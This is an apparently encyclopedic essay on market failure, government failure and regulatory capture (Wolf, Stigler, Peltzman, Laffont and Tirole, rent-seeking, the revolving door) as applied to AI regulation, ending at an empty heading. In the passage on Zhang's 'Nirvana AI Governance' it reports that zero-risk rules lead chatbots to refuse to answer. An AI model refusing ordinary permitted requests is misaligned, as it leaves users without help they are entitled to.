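# Government failure and the regulation of AI

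## What market failure and government failure are

Government failure occurs when government action, or inaction caused by the political process, produces a worse result than an available alternative. Its counterpart, market failure, occurs when voluntary trade leaves possible gains unrealised. Since the 1960s, some economists have argued that evidence that a market works badly does not show that regulation will work better, because legislatures and agencies also fail, for reasons economists can study. This matters for artificial intelligence because many proposals to regulate it start from a market failure, such as harm to people who never bought the product, and much of the opposition starts from doubts about the regulator.

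### Market failure

Economists measure both market failure and government failure against Pareto efficiency. An arrangement is Pareto efficient when nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. A change that helps at least one person and hurts no one is called a Pareto improvement, and an arrangement is inefficient if such a change is possible. Pareto efficiency doesn't measure fairness, so an economy in which one person owns nearly everything can be Pareto efficient.

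Competitive markets reach such a point on their own only under demanding conditions. The American economist Francis Bator catalogued the exceptions in his 1958 paper *The Anatomy of Market Failure*, and the standard list now has four entries.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. Suppose a company sells access to a language model and some customers use it to write fraudulent messages. The people who lose money had no part in the sale. The price doesn't include their losses, so the company sells more access, or spends less on safeguards, than it would if it had to pay for those losses.

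A public good is something that many people can use at once and that a supplier cannot easily withhold from those who do not pay. A published method for testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is an example: every developer can use it, and each would prefer that another one paid for the research. Charles Wolf, an economist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, treated public goods as the extreme case of goods with external benefits. Wolf (1978), in *A Theory of "Non-Market Failure"*, gave a condition for the efficient amount that, in simplified notation, reads

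MC = v + E

where MC is the cost of one more unit, v is what the buyer would pay for it, and E is the sum of what the unit is worth to everybody else (a negative number if it harms them). A market responds to v and ignores E. With a pure public good there is no individual buyer, v is zero, and all of the value sits in E, so an unaided market supplies too little or nothing.

Information asymmetry means that one party knows something relevant that the other does not. A developer may have spent months testing its model, while the hospital that licenses it has seen a sales presentation and a short trial. Buyers who cannot tell a reliable system from an unreliable one will not pay extra for reliability, so developers have less reason to supply it.

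Market power is a seller's ability to keep prices above the competitive level without losing its customers. It often comes from increasing returns. Training a large model has a large one-time cost, and serving one more user costs comparatively little, so the seller with the most users has the lowest cost per user. This is one reason there are few frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

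Wolf's list was slightly different. He put externalities and public goods together, classed poor information under "market imperfections", and added unfair distribution, while acknowledging that most economists leave it out. He also insisted that market failure is a necessary but not sufficient condition for government intervention. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had made the same point long before, arguing that the drawbacks of interference may, in a particular case, be worse than the shortcomings of private enterprise. *The Failure of Market Failure* (Zerbe and McCurdy, 1999) describes how policy analysts later turned this into a routine, in which they identify the market failure and then work out which bureaucratic malfunctions intervention is likely to bring.

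### How government failure got its name

In the 1950s welfare economists had a detailed account of how markets fail but no comparable account of how governments fail when they try to correct them. As a result, when markets failed, "'ideal' government was assumed to be the alternative", as the American economist James Buchanan put it (quoted in Dollery, 1994, *Perspectives on Wolf's Theory of Nonmarket Failure*).

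The British economist Ronald Coase complained in 1964 that the literature had a category "market failure" but no category "government failure". He thought that studying optimal systems had distracted his colleagues from how alternative arrangements work in practice. He wrote that economists would make little progress until they saw that "we are choosing between social arrangements which are all more or less failures". Roland McKean used the term "government failure" a year later in *The Unseen Hand in Government*, an article on the limits of the idea that an invisible hand steers officials towards the general good.

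By then, Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had supplied a method in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a founding text of public choice. This field studies politics on the assumption that voters, politicians and officials respond to incentives as buyers and sellers do. Using the same account of human motives for markets and government matters because, in a model where managers pursue profit and officials pursue the common good, officials do better by assumption. A public choice economist asks what a voter gains from studying a bill when one vote almost never decides anything, and what a larger budget is worth to the head of an agency. The analysis does not require anyone to be dishonest. It also does not always favour less regulation, since it predicts that companies will lobby against good rules that cost them money as well as for bad rules that protect them.

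Wolf wanted a broader theory because, according to Dollery, he thought public choice neglected inertia, tradition and standard operating routines. He also drew his dividing line differently, between organisations funded by customers' payments and those funded by taxes, donations or other income. Universities and charities are therefore in the same group as ministries.

### Why government failure has causes of its own

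Public output such as environmental regulation usually has no market price, so the national accounts value it at what it cost to produce, whether or not it does any good. Wolf added that a single agency usually has sole charge of its field, so its results cannot be compared with a rival's, and that agencies have neither a profit-and-loss statement nor a reliable way to shut down what does not work.

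On the demand side, politicians earn credit for publicising a problem and legislating a remedy, and much less for running the remedy well. They also plan over a shorter period than it may take to understand the problem. Wolf's later work, which Dollery summarises, emphasised "decoupling", his term for the way the people who benefit from a programme are often not the people who pay for it. A subsidy to one industry gives a few firms a large gain and costs each taxpayer almost nothing, so only the firms organise. When a programme instead benefits nearly everyone at the expense of a small group, a majority may vote for more of it than they would buy with their own money.

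From these conditions Wolf derived four types of nonmarket failure. The one at the centre of the theory he called "internalities", the private goals by which an organisation judges itself. An agency without sales figures still has to decide whom to promote and which office gets more money. It adopts standards for the purpose, and these can drift away from what the agency is for. American postmasters, in one of Wolf's examples, drew pay according to how many employees, branch offices and trucks they had. In another, a Chief of Naval Operations in 1972 urged his commanders to meet their spending targets, because a shortfall could lower the ceiling for the following year. The formula for a public good shows the effect. Where the efficient amount satisfies MC = E, an agency with goals of its own works to

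MC + N = E

where N is the added cost, per unit, of serving those goals. The agency takes account of E, which the market ignored, and brings in N, which the market would have kept smaller. Wolf asked which distortion is larger and replied that the answer is "in general, indeterminate".

His second type is redundant and rising costs, which appear when an organisation's income does not depend on what it spends to produce a given result. Wolf cites estimates that the costs of several dozen American weapons systems rose threefold on average between the start of development and delivery. The third type is derived externalities, the side effects of policy that an agency neither foresees nor bears. The US Environmental Protection Agency's noise standards for aircraft, for example, unexpectedly caused friction with Britain and France over Concorde. Some side effects are welcome. After a Dutch sea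 barrier at Veere destroyed mussel and oyster beds, trout farming and small-boat tourism replaced them. The last type is distributional inequity, which in the public sector concerns power more than income. Regulation gives some people authority over others, which they can use arbitrarily.

The British economist Julian Le Grand thought this scheme partly mistaken. Dollery reports his objections. State water and power companies charge for what they supply, yet are often inefficient. Le Grand also saw no reason why public bodies should cause more unforeseen side effects than private ones, and he observed that managers in large corporations have private goals too. Dollery defends Wolf on several of these points, but the one about corporations is hard to dismiss. A technology company that spends its investors' money for years before it earns a profit has a weak bottom line during that time. Wolf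 granted that internalities exist in firms but held that competition keeps them smaller. He also noted that some private construction and energy projects had overrun their budgets by more than public ones.

Le Grand (1991), in *The theory of government failure*, classified government failure by whether the government provides a service, subsidises it or regulates it. All three can produce inefficiency and inequity, in different forms and to different degrees, and only evidence, not theory, can show whether the result is worse than the market failure it replaced. On this view, a public computing centre, a research grant and a licence requirement for AI developers should each be assessed separately, because a record of wasteful procurement, for example, is little help in predicting how a disclosure rule would work.

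William Keech and Michael Munger (2015) go further in *The anatomy of government failure*. They count much of what economists blame on markets as the failure of governments, since the state sets up the institutions on which a market's success depends. In the fraud example, if courts made the seller of the model compensate the victims, the losses would become part of the seller's costs and the externality would shrink. Whether a harm is external depends in part on liability law, so the same gap can be called a market failure or a government failure.

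They also separate failures of substance from failures of procedure. A state fails in substance when it does not keep order, protect property or run tolerable courts. It fails in procedure when its way of making decisions picks the wrong option. In The Daily Economy's *Government Failure in One Lesson*, Munger imagines five citizens who vote on a dam. Three would gain a little and two would lose their homes. If, for example, each of the three gained $1,000 and each of the two lost $50,000, the dam would win by three votes to two and leave the group $97,000 worse off. An expert survey may do no better, since a citizen who wants the dam can exaggerate its value to him without penalty.

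### What counts as a government failure

Ordinary usage is much looser than these definitions. In *Defining Government Failure*, Orbach (2013) argues that the term needs clearer criteria and that perfection should not be one of them. Comparing government action with an available alternative mostly meets that need.

A critic of a policy has a case of government failure when he can name a feasible alternative and show that it does better by a stated standard. If he resents an age limit on AI companions only because he values freedom more than the legislators do, he disagrees with them about values. Under the economic version of the test in a Brookings study of American policy, government fails when it should not have intervened at all, or when it could have solved the same problem with greater net benefits.

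Redistribution is also distinct from government failure. A tax on AI companies that pays for retraining is not a failure just because it makes their shareholders poorer, as intended. It would be a failure if another tax could have raised the same money with less damage. Wolf did count unfair outcomes as failures, but only against an explicit social or ethical norm.

Government failure can occur without corruption or state collapse. An official who sells a licence is corrupt, and the sale may well cause a government failure, but most of the mechanisms Wolf described can operate without wrongdoing. A postmaster who took on more staff under that pay system broke no rule. Munger calls failed states the clearest examples of substantive failure, but a country with honest courts and a sound currency can still pass a bad statute on AI. Arguments over regulation nearly always concern these more ordinary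 failures.

Whether a government can fail by doing nothing is more disputed. The free-market economist Milton Friedman held that the government's solution is usually as bad as the problem, and in that tradition "government failure" means action that went wrong. Orbach's *A State of Inaction* traces how the phrase came to suggest that inaction is always better, and his essay *What Is Government Failure?* (2013) rejects that suggestion. A state that ignores pollution allows some people to harm others, and calling this "inaction" is a matter of framing. American law supports both views. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule, but in 2007 it held, by five votes to four, that the Environmental Protection Agency had acted arbitrarily in refusing a petition for rules on greenhouse gases.

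On the comparative definition, inaction is a government failure when an available measure would have done better and the political process explains why nobody adopted it. A legislature that drops a beneficial bill because the affected companies threatened its members' seats has failed, but one that drops a licensing bill after studying it and concluding that licences would cost more than they save has not. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, and hindsight makes it harder because after a disaster almost anyone can name the precaution that would have prevented it. Orbach warns that inquiries made in hindsight leave out what officials knew at the time, what precautions were available to them and what their budget was.

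### The nirvana fallacy

In 1969 the American economist Harold Demsetz used the term "nirvana approach" for the error of condemning a real institution by comparing it with an ideal one. Economists now usually call it the "nirvana fallacy". Demsetz proposed comparing real arrangements with each other instead. He was criticising a 1962 paper by Kenneth Arrow, who later won a Nobel prize, on why a free-enterprise economy would invest too little in invention. *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), published by the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank that favours free markets, reproduces the main passages.

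Demsetz found three fallacies in the approach. One is the belief that the grass is always greener on the other side. Arrow had concluded that government, or some other body outside the profit system, should finance research. Demsetz replied that examining the free-enterprise system alone cannot show whether the alternative would do better. Munger and Keech (2015) illustrate the mistake with an emperor judging a singing contest, who hears the first singer and assumes that the second cannot be worse.

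Another fallacy is the free lunch. Arrow noted that the economy lacked markets for shifting certain risks to people willing to bear them, and he called the result non-optimal. Demsetz said that if such a market costs more to run than it is worth, its absence wastes nothing. Similarly, nobody calls a mining company inefficient for leaving some ore in the ground when raising it costs too much.

Demsetz called the remaining fallacy "the people could be different." People with insurance take less care (moral hazard), so insurers refuse to cover some risks. Anyone who calls this a defect of the market is comparing it with a world in which insured people are as careful as everyone else. Demsetz treated their carelessness as a cost like any other.

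Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, applies the three fallacies to AI policy. Zhang argues that advocates of human oversight list the errors of machines but don't examine those of the human overseers, and that advocates of licensing and audits describe the profit motive of AI companies but don't explain why a government short of technical expertise would manage the risk better. Zhang's example of the free lunch fallacy is Article 4 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI. The article prohibits so many kinds of output that Zhang reads it as a zero-risk standard, which makes providers cautious and leaves users with chatbots that refuse to answer. The third fallacy appears in demands that AI systems explain their decisions more fully than people can explain theirs, and in a proposed legal duty on language models to tell the truth, even though the models learn from text that careless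 people wrote.

The essay is short and selects its examples, so it cannot show how common these errors are. Zhang says that it does not challenge any specific proposal's conclusion. This is right, because licensing could work even if an argument for it is poor. The defence of self-regulation is weaker. Zhang writes that self-regulation works especially well where users can see the improvement, and that companies under sufficient market pressure will reduce the risks of their systems "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". But users who can see whether a chatbot has become more helpful do not see or bear a loss that falls on a stranger, and such losses are the usual reason for proposing regulation.

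Critics of regulation can commit the same fallacy by comparing a real agency, with its delays and lobbyists, with a market in which every buyer is well informed and every injured outsider receives compensation. Orbach finds the error common among both critics and advocates of regulation. The Fraser Institute's own chapter makes it too. Demsetz only asked his readers to suppose that the missing markets would cost more than they were worth, but the chapter treats their absence as proof of this and calls that absence "a market success". A market may be missing for other reasons, and its absence alone doesn't show which reason applies.

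Munger reports that he and Keech examined five procedures for choosing among outcomes and found that none reliably picks the one an all-knowing, benevolent dictator would choose. Every procedure fails by that standard, but the dam vote is a government failure in the comparative sense only if five real people could have used a better procedure. A better one might have been a rule that those who want the dam must buy out those who would lose their homes. That rule would have stopped the dam, though it would also let one stubborn owner block a good dam.

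### A worked comparison

Invented figures show how the comparison works. A company is about to release a model whose expected harm to outsiders, meaning the probability of harm multiplied by its size, is $100m. A proposed rule would remove 60% of that harm and would cost $20m in compliance and administration. If H is the expected harm, r the share that the rule removes and C its total cost, the net gain over having no rule is

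rH − C = 0.6 × $100m − $20m = $40m

Now suppose the industry captures the rule, that is, steers it towards its own interest. The captured rule removes only half as much harm, or 30% of the expected harm, and adds $15m of lost competition because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. The result is a net loss of $5m ($30m − $35m), so having no rule is better. If the expected harm were $400m, the same captured rule would produce a net gain of $85m.

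| Expected harm | Rule | Harm removed | Cost | Net gain over no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | as designed | $60m | $20m | $40m |
| $100m | captured | $30m | $35m | −$5m |
| $400m | as designed | $240m | $20m | $220m |
| $400m | captured | $120m | $35m | $85m |

The rule as designed pays for itself once the expected harm exceeds about $33m, and the captured rule once it exceeds about $117m. Between those figures, whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how well the political process works. These estimates also leave out the cost of moving to the new system. *Where's Coase?*, from the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics, quotes a passage in which Coase says this cost should be counted along with the cost of running the system.

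The last row of the table shows a government failure if the rule as designed was achievable, because capture then wasted $135m. Repealing the rule would still be a mistake, because it would lose the remaining $85m. If lobbying had kept the legislature from passing any rule, that would have been the larger failure.

Two people can agree on how capture affects the rule and still disagree about keeping it, because one puts the chance of a $10bn loss at 1%, an expected harm of $100m, and the other puts it at 4%, an expected harm of $400m. Higher expected harm strengthens the case for the flawed rule only if the rule still reduces that harm. If the rule instead raised harm by 5% at the same $35m cost, it would cause an expected loss of $40m on the lower estimate and $55m on the higher one.

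## How an industry comes to shape its regulator

In the worked example, an industry steered a rule away from the public interest and towards its own. Economists call this regulatory capture. It needs explaining in a democracy because an industry's customers have many more votes than its shareholders and managers. Economists developed most of the explanation between 1965 and 1991, starting with a question about groups in general.

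### Why a few companies organise and millions of customers do not

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the American economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that self-interested people in a large group will usually do nothing for the group, even when they all agree on what they want and how to get it. He was disputing the common assumption that a group with a shared interest will act on it much as one person would. For example, if a consumers' lobby persuades the government to lower a tariff, every buyer pays the lower price, including those who gave the lobby nothing. Each buyer therefore does best by leaving the work to others.

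Suppose a rule lets five equally large firms raise their prices, so that each firm gains $20m a year and each of their 100 million customers loses $1.50. In total, the customers lose $150m and the firms gain $100m. Any one of the firms would profit even if it paid for an entire $5m campaign to keep the rule. For a customer, an hour spent writing a letter of protest would be worth more than the $1.50, and the letter would change very little. Olson called a group "privileged" when at least one member gains enough to act alone, and "latent" when it is so large that no single contribution makes a noticeable difference. Frontier AI developers are few enough to come close to being a privileged group.

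American trade associations fitted the argument. Olson cites a count of 421 of them in the metal products industry, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. Even in small groups, however, members usually contribute less than would be best for the group as a whole, and the largest members contribute more than their share. Large groups need to compel people to contribute or offer a benefit that only members receive. The American Farm Bureau's lobbying power was a by-product of such a benefit. In its early years it offered farmers who joined priority access to the county's government-paid agricultural adviser, and by 1921 it had 466,000 members.

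Olson did not think business as a whole was unusually powerful, because it is itself a large latent group. He noted that particular industries kept winning tariffs and tax loopholes while business in general failed to stop progressive taxation and social-welfare laws. His theory therefore predicts that industries will have influence mainly over narrow questions that matter greatly to a few firms and attract little attention from anyone else.

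### Regulation as something an industry buys

George Stigler, a Chicago economist who later won a Nobel prize, used Olson's reasoning to explain where regulation comes from. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Readers have identified him with the phrase "regulatory capture" ever since, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he did not use it in the article.

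Stigler began with why an industry would want regulation. The state can coerce people, which no company can do, and he thought an industry might want it to use that power in four ways: to hand over tax money, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes (butter producers want to suppress margarine) or fix prices. He thought that an industry with political power would usually prefer control over entry to cash. American oil import quotas cost consumers about $5bn a year in higher prices, and he reckoned the industry would have been equally content with $2.5bn in cash. But a cash subsidy would have attracted new refiners, and the existing ones would have had to share it with them.

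Politicians supply the regulation, and their parties need votes and resources. An industry can offer both, through campaign contributions, help with fund-raising or jobs for party workers. Voters have to judge many policies at once and at long intervals, so they learn little about any one of them. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries faces determined opposition from all ten, while the many people he has protected hardly notice.

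The industry doesn't get everything a cartel would choose. Small firms have more weight in politics than in the market, so the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. Official procedures also cause delay and give outsiders a say, as when a town fights the closure of an unprofitable railway line.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to them. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds on a lorry that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Across 48 states, limits for four-wheel lorries were higher where farmers owned more lorries, where rail journeys were longer, so that lorries threatened the railways less, and where roads were better.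 These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel lorries and a quarter for six-wheel lorries, for which the link with road quality was too weak to distinguish from chance. Higher limits on better roads also fit a public-interest explanation, since heavy lorries damage poor roads.

Stigler's other test, on when states began to license 11 occupations, gave weaker results. He expected states to license an occupation earlier where it was larger and more concentrated in cities. More than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he wrote that the results were "not robust". Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, judged the economists' version of capture theory the most promising one available, but found significant weaknesses in the theory and the evidence for it.

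Later readers have objected mainly to the words "as a rule". The ProMarket collection *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) includes a "skeptical note" by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and an essay by Richard Epstein, who writes in its title that industry "often comes second" in interest-group politics. Another ProMarket essay lists five core weaknesses in Stigler's article, beginning with overclaiming.

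### Why the industry gets only part of what it wants

Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, gave the theory a more general form in 1976. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* he imagined a regulator who sets a price and wants as much political support as possible. Support M falls when the price p rises, because customers are angry, and increases with the industry's profit π, because the industry is grateful. The regulator does best where

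π′(p) = −M_p / M_π

Here π′(p) is the extra profit from a slightly higher price, M_p is the change in support when the price rises, and M_π is the change in support when profit rises. Since M_p is negative, the right-hand side is positive. Profit is therefore still rising with price at the price the regulator sets, so that price is below the one a monopolist would choose.

An invented market shows why. Customers buy 100 − p units at price p, and each unit costs $20 to make. A monopolist would charge $60 and earn $1,600. If the regulator cuts the price to $55, the industry loses only $25 and customers gain about $212, so the regulator wins plenty of goodwill and provokes little opposition. A cut from $30 to $25 would take $325 from the industry and give customers about $362. At some price, which depends on how effectively each side turns money into political support, a further cut would lose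 the regulator more support than it gained. The consumer groups that became powerful in the 1960s and 1970s fit Peltzman's version more easily than Stigler's, because Peltzman's regulator weighs up several groups and needn't favour business.

Peltzman later acknowledged that a rule can serve the public and still protect large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his examples. The US Food and Drug Administration requires proof that a new drug is safe and effective, and large established companies can afford this far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the market.

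### An agency that can hide what it knows

Stigler and Peltzman said little about the agency itself. Legislatures delegate regulation to officials who have the time and training to learn what legislators do not know. This creates a principal-agent problem, in which legislators have difficulty getting officials to serve their aims because they cannot fully observe what the officials do or know. Laffont and Tirole modelled capture as a problem of this kind, with a legislature, an agency and a regulated monopoly, in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, a 1988 working paper published in a journal in 1991.

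The firm's cost per unit is β − e, where β depends on its technology and e on how hard its managers work to cut costs. The legislature sees the final cost but not β or e, so it can't tell whether a firm's costs are low because its managers worked hard or because it was lucky in its technology.

In an invented example, with figures in millions of dollars, a firm builds one power station using either efficient or inefficient technology. The efficient technology makes the station cheaper to build by 2. Cutting costs by e also takes effort, for which the managers need e²/2 in compensation. If the legislature asks an inefficient firm to cut costs by 6, the legislature must pay 18 for that effort. An efficient firm that pretends to be inefficient can reach the same final cost by cutting only 4, for which its managers need only 8. It collects 18 and keeps the difference of 10, which economists call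 an information rent.

Now the agency investigates. Sometimes it finds proof of the firm's technology and sometimes it finds nothing. It can't forge proof, but officials who have found some can keep it to themselves and report that the search failed. If they disclose that the firm is efficient, the legislature changes the contract and the firm loses its 10. The firm is therefore willing to spend up to 10 on their silence. The favours need not be bribes. Laffont and Tirole mention later jobs, friendships, an absence of public criticism and donations to politicians with influence over the agency. Such favours are an inefficient way to pay someone, so a benefit worth $1 to the officials costs the firm $1 + λ. To keep the agency honest, the legislature has to add a reward for disclosure of at least

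R(e) / (1 + λ)

where R(e) is the firm's information rent. If λ is 1, the reward is 5.

The legislature can also make silence less valuable. If it asks an inefficient firm to cut costs by only 4, it pays the firm 8. An efficient firm that pretends to be inefficient then keeps 6, and the reward falls to 3. But a firm that really is inefficient now has costs 2 higher than before. In the model the best policy uses both methods, so the threat of capture pushes contracts towards cost-plus terms, under which the government pays whatever the firm spends and the firm has little reason to economise.

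Under this policy the firm and the agency exchange no favours, and the firm earns a smaller rent than if it could not influence the agency. The threat of capture still leaves society worse off, because of the rewards and the weaker contracts. Finding no bribery therefore doesn't show that capture does no harm.

Laffont and Tirole (1991) conclude that a group has more power when it gains from inefficient regulation, because officials do favours by concealing information. If pollution rises with output, for example, local environmentalists and the firm both want the legislature to remain ignorant of the firm's efficiency, the environmentalists because ignorance leads to lower output and the firm because it protects its rent. Better-organised environmentalists can therefore make the firm richer, provided that the government cannot close it. If they instead want the firm to install equipment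 that reduces pollution, they gain from efficient regulation and have no such influence. The model assumes that the legislature cares only about social welfare, which Laffont and Tirole call an oversimplification. A legislature that the industry also supports might not want the agency's proof.

### The cost of competing for privileges

Companies also waste resources competing for a privilege before any of them receives it. This is called rent-seeking, which means spending resources to win a privilege from government instead of producing something of value. Gordon Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (first published in 1967) begins by noting that economists deplored monopolies and tariffs, yet their studies kept finding that the costs were very small. Those studies counted the purchases that buyers gave up, but treated the extra money buyers paid for what they still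 bought as a harmless transfer to the seller. Theft is also a transfer, but thieves spend time on burglary and householders spend money on locks, and that time and money could have produced something else.

The standard model treats lobbying as a contest. In the form that Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, sets out for two political parties, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. With n equal rivals for a prize V, a rival who spends x while total spending is X expects to gain

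V × x/X − x

When nobody can do better by changing his own spending, each rival spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend V(n − 1)/n. For a prize of 100 the results are:

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spent | Expected gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

When there are more rivals, each spends less, but together they waste more. Competition normally benefits the public because companies offer better or cheaper products. Here they compete for a fixed prize, and their combined spending uses up most of its value.

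The trade economist Anne Krueger named rent-seeking in her 1974 paper *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, which described how it worked under import licensing. Where a government allocated licences in proportion to factory capacity, a manufacturer with idle machines could still profit by adding capacity, because it would then qualify for more licences. Krueger estimated that rents of all kinds in India came to 7.3% of national income in 1964, and that import licences alone in Turkey were worth about 15% of gross national product in 1968.

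Those figures measure the value of the prizes, not what people spent to win them. *Rent Seeking in India* (Mohammad and Whalley, 1984) put the cost for 1980–81 at 30–45% of GNP by assuming that the waste equals the value of the rents. But in the contest above, two rivals waste only half of the prize. Some of the spending may also be payments to other people, such as bribes, which don't use up labour or materials. Krueger argued that even bribes lead to some waste, because the prospect of receiving them makes people compete for government jobs, for example by staying longer in education or waiting unemployed for a post.

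### Material, cultural and information capture

The models so far describe material capture, in which officials or politicians respond to money, jobs, votes or a quieter life. James Kwak, an American law professor, described another form in his essay *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*. Regulators may come to see the world as the industry does without expecting anything in return. Kwak thought this more likely when they identify with the people they regulate, see them as having higher status, or belong to the same social networks. A bank examiner who studied with bankers and admires their skill may find their arguments more convincing than the same arguments from a consumer group. Rules on gifts and later employment would do little to prevent this. Cultural capture is also hard to prove, since an examiner might agree with the bankers because they are right.

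In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), Wendy Wagner, another American law professor, described how companies can gain control of a rule without favours or sympathy, by supplying too much information. An American agency that ignores a significant comment risks losing in court, so officials have to work through whatever arrives, and a company that files a thousand technical pages doesn't pay for the time it takes to read them. Public-interest groups with few staff drop out, leaving the agency to discuss details with the industry. A disclosure requirement could make this problem worse, even though it could help in Laffont and Tirole's model, where the firm benefits from keeping information hidden.

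Moral campaigners and commercial interests can support the same rule. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, named this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983, after two groups that supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on religious grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the bans because they closed legal competitors for a day. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morality.

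A rule backed by such a coalition can still be good, since Sunday closing might have reduced drunkenness whoever profited from it. But the commercial partner often influences the details. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler's *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) describes how environmentalists and producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States both supported rules that led new power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. A simple limit on emissions would have let the power stations switch to low-sulphur coal from the West, often at lower cost. The choice of scrubbers protected eastern mines from that competition.

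### Evidence from airlines, lobbyists and the revolving door

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry and fares on American interstate routes, is the best-known case. Stigler noted that it had not allowed a single new major long-distance airline since its creation in 1938. A Senate inquiry under Edward Kennedy later found that the board had granted none of the 79 applications from companies seeking to enter the scheduled airline business between 1950 and 1974.

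The board did not control flights within a single state, so their fares can be compared with those it did control. In the mid-1970s, a ticket from Los Angeles to San Francisco (338 miles) cost $18.75, while one from Boston to Washington (399 miles), a route under the board's control, cost $41.67. Weather and traffic differed between the routes, but probably not enough to explain a fare more than twice as high.

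But the airlines didn't become especially rich. They couldn't compete on fares, so they competed with frequent flights, better meals and half-empty aircraft, which used up much of the revenue from high fares. In 1978 Congress passed a law ending the board's control of fares and routes, although most of the large airlines opposed it, and the board closed at the end of 1984. Stigler's theory explains the 40 years of protection more easily than it explains why the protection ended.

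Lobbyists' revenue gives a clearer measure of what connections are worth. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, studies American lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress, comparing each one's revenue before and after that member left office. When a senator left, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked in that senator's office immediately fell by 24% on average and stayed down. The lobbyists knew as much about legislation as before, so clients must have been paying partly for access to the senator. The study doesn't show whether that access changed any law, and it concerns legislators rather than regulators.

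The "revolving door" also connects agencies with the companies they regulate, as officials leave to take jobs in the industry. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains why a company might reward a lenient official with a future job rather than a hidden payment. Hiring is visible, so officials still at the agency can infer from each appointment that the company rewards leniency.

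In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann report that examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Examiners were also more lenient towards other prospective employers, and later inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests lower quality. Firms' hiring of examiners who already thought well of their applications could explain the first finding, but not the leniency towards firms that never hired them.

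Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) seem to respond differently. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan and colleagues, 2015) followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of accounting misrepresentation between 1990 and 2007. The study's measures of toughness included how much money the SEC recovered and whether it named the chief executive as a defendant. On the whole, lawyers who went on to private law firms had been tougher.

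The two results are compatible. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants to hire someone who has proved his skill by winning in court. A patent examiner has less to gain from a reputation for refusing patents if his next employer earns its money by obtaining them. A ban on all such moves would remove the good incentive along with the bad one and could make the agency's jobs harder to fill. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, it is usually more efficient to allow or forbid a move according to what the official reported while in office.

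### What would prove capture

Nearly anyone who loses an argument with a regulator can claim that the other side has captured it. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), which they edited. They ask anyone who alleges capture to state what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute with evidence, and then to show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. The accuser must also show that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about, in a way that could plausibly have caused it.

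Studies of outcomes often fail on the last point. Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) shows why, using a model of a regulator who approves new products while learning about the companies that make them. Older and larger companies can get faster approval merely because the regulator knows them better, even if they have never hired a lobbyist. Proof of lobbying is not enough either, because companies also lobby without success, or for rules that the agency would have adopted anyway.

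By this standard, the refusals and the fares make a strong case against the Civil Aeronautics Board on the first two points. The last point is less clear. Established airlines opposed applications from newcomers, but Congress had also told the board to promote a stable industry after the turmoil of the 1930s. Some of the protection may have come from officials following that old instruction too closely.

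Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a comparable replacement. Under weak capture, the industry has reduced the benefits of regulation, but the regulation still does more good than harm. In the worked example, the captured rule was a case of strong capture when the expected harm was $100m and weak capture when it was $400m, although the industry did the same thing in both cases. Stigler wrote mostly about industries that wanted barriers against rivals, but Carpenter and Moss add that an industry may also press for weaker rules or less enforcement, which they call corrosive capture. Repeal can be a remedy when incumbents use a licence to keep out rivals, but when they have spent years weakening a safety rule, repealing it would give them the rest of what they wanted.

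## Evidence on who shapes AI rules

People who warn that the AI industry will capture its regulator often mean opposite things. Some expect the leading developers to get strict rules that keep rivals out, as the Civil Aeronautics Board kept out new airlines. Others expect the industry to get weak rules or none, which Carpenter and Moss would call corrosive capture. Evidence for one claim is often evidence against the other.

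### Moats and weak rules

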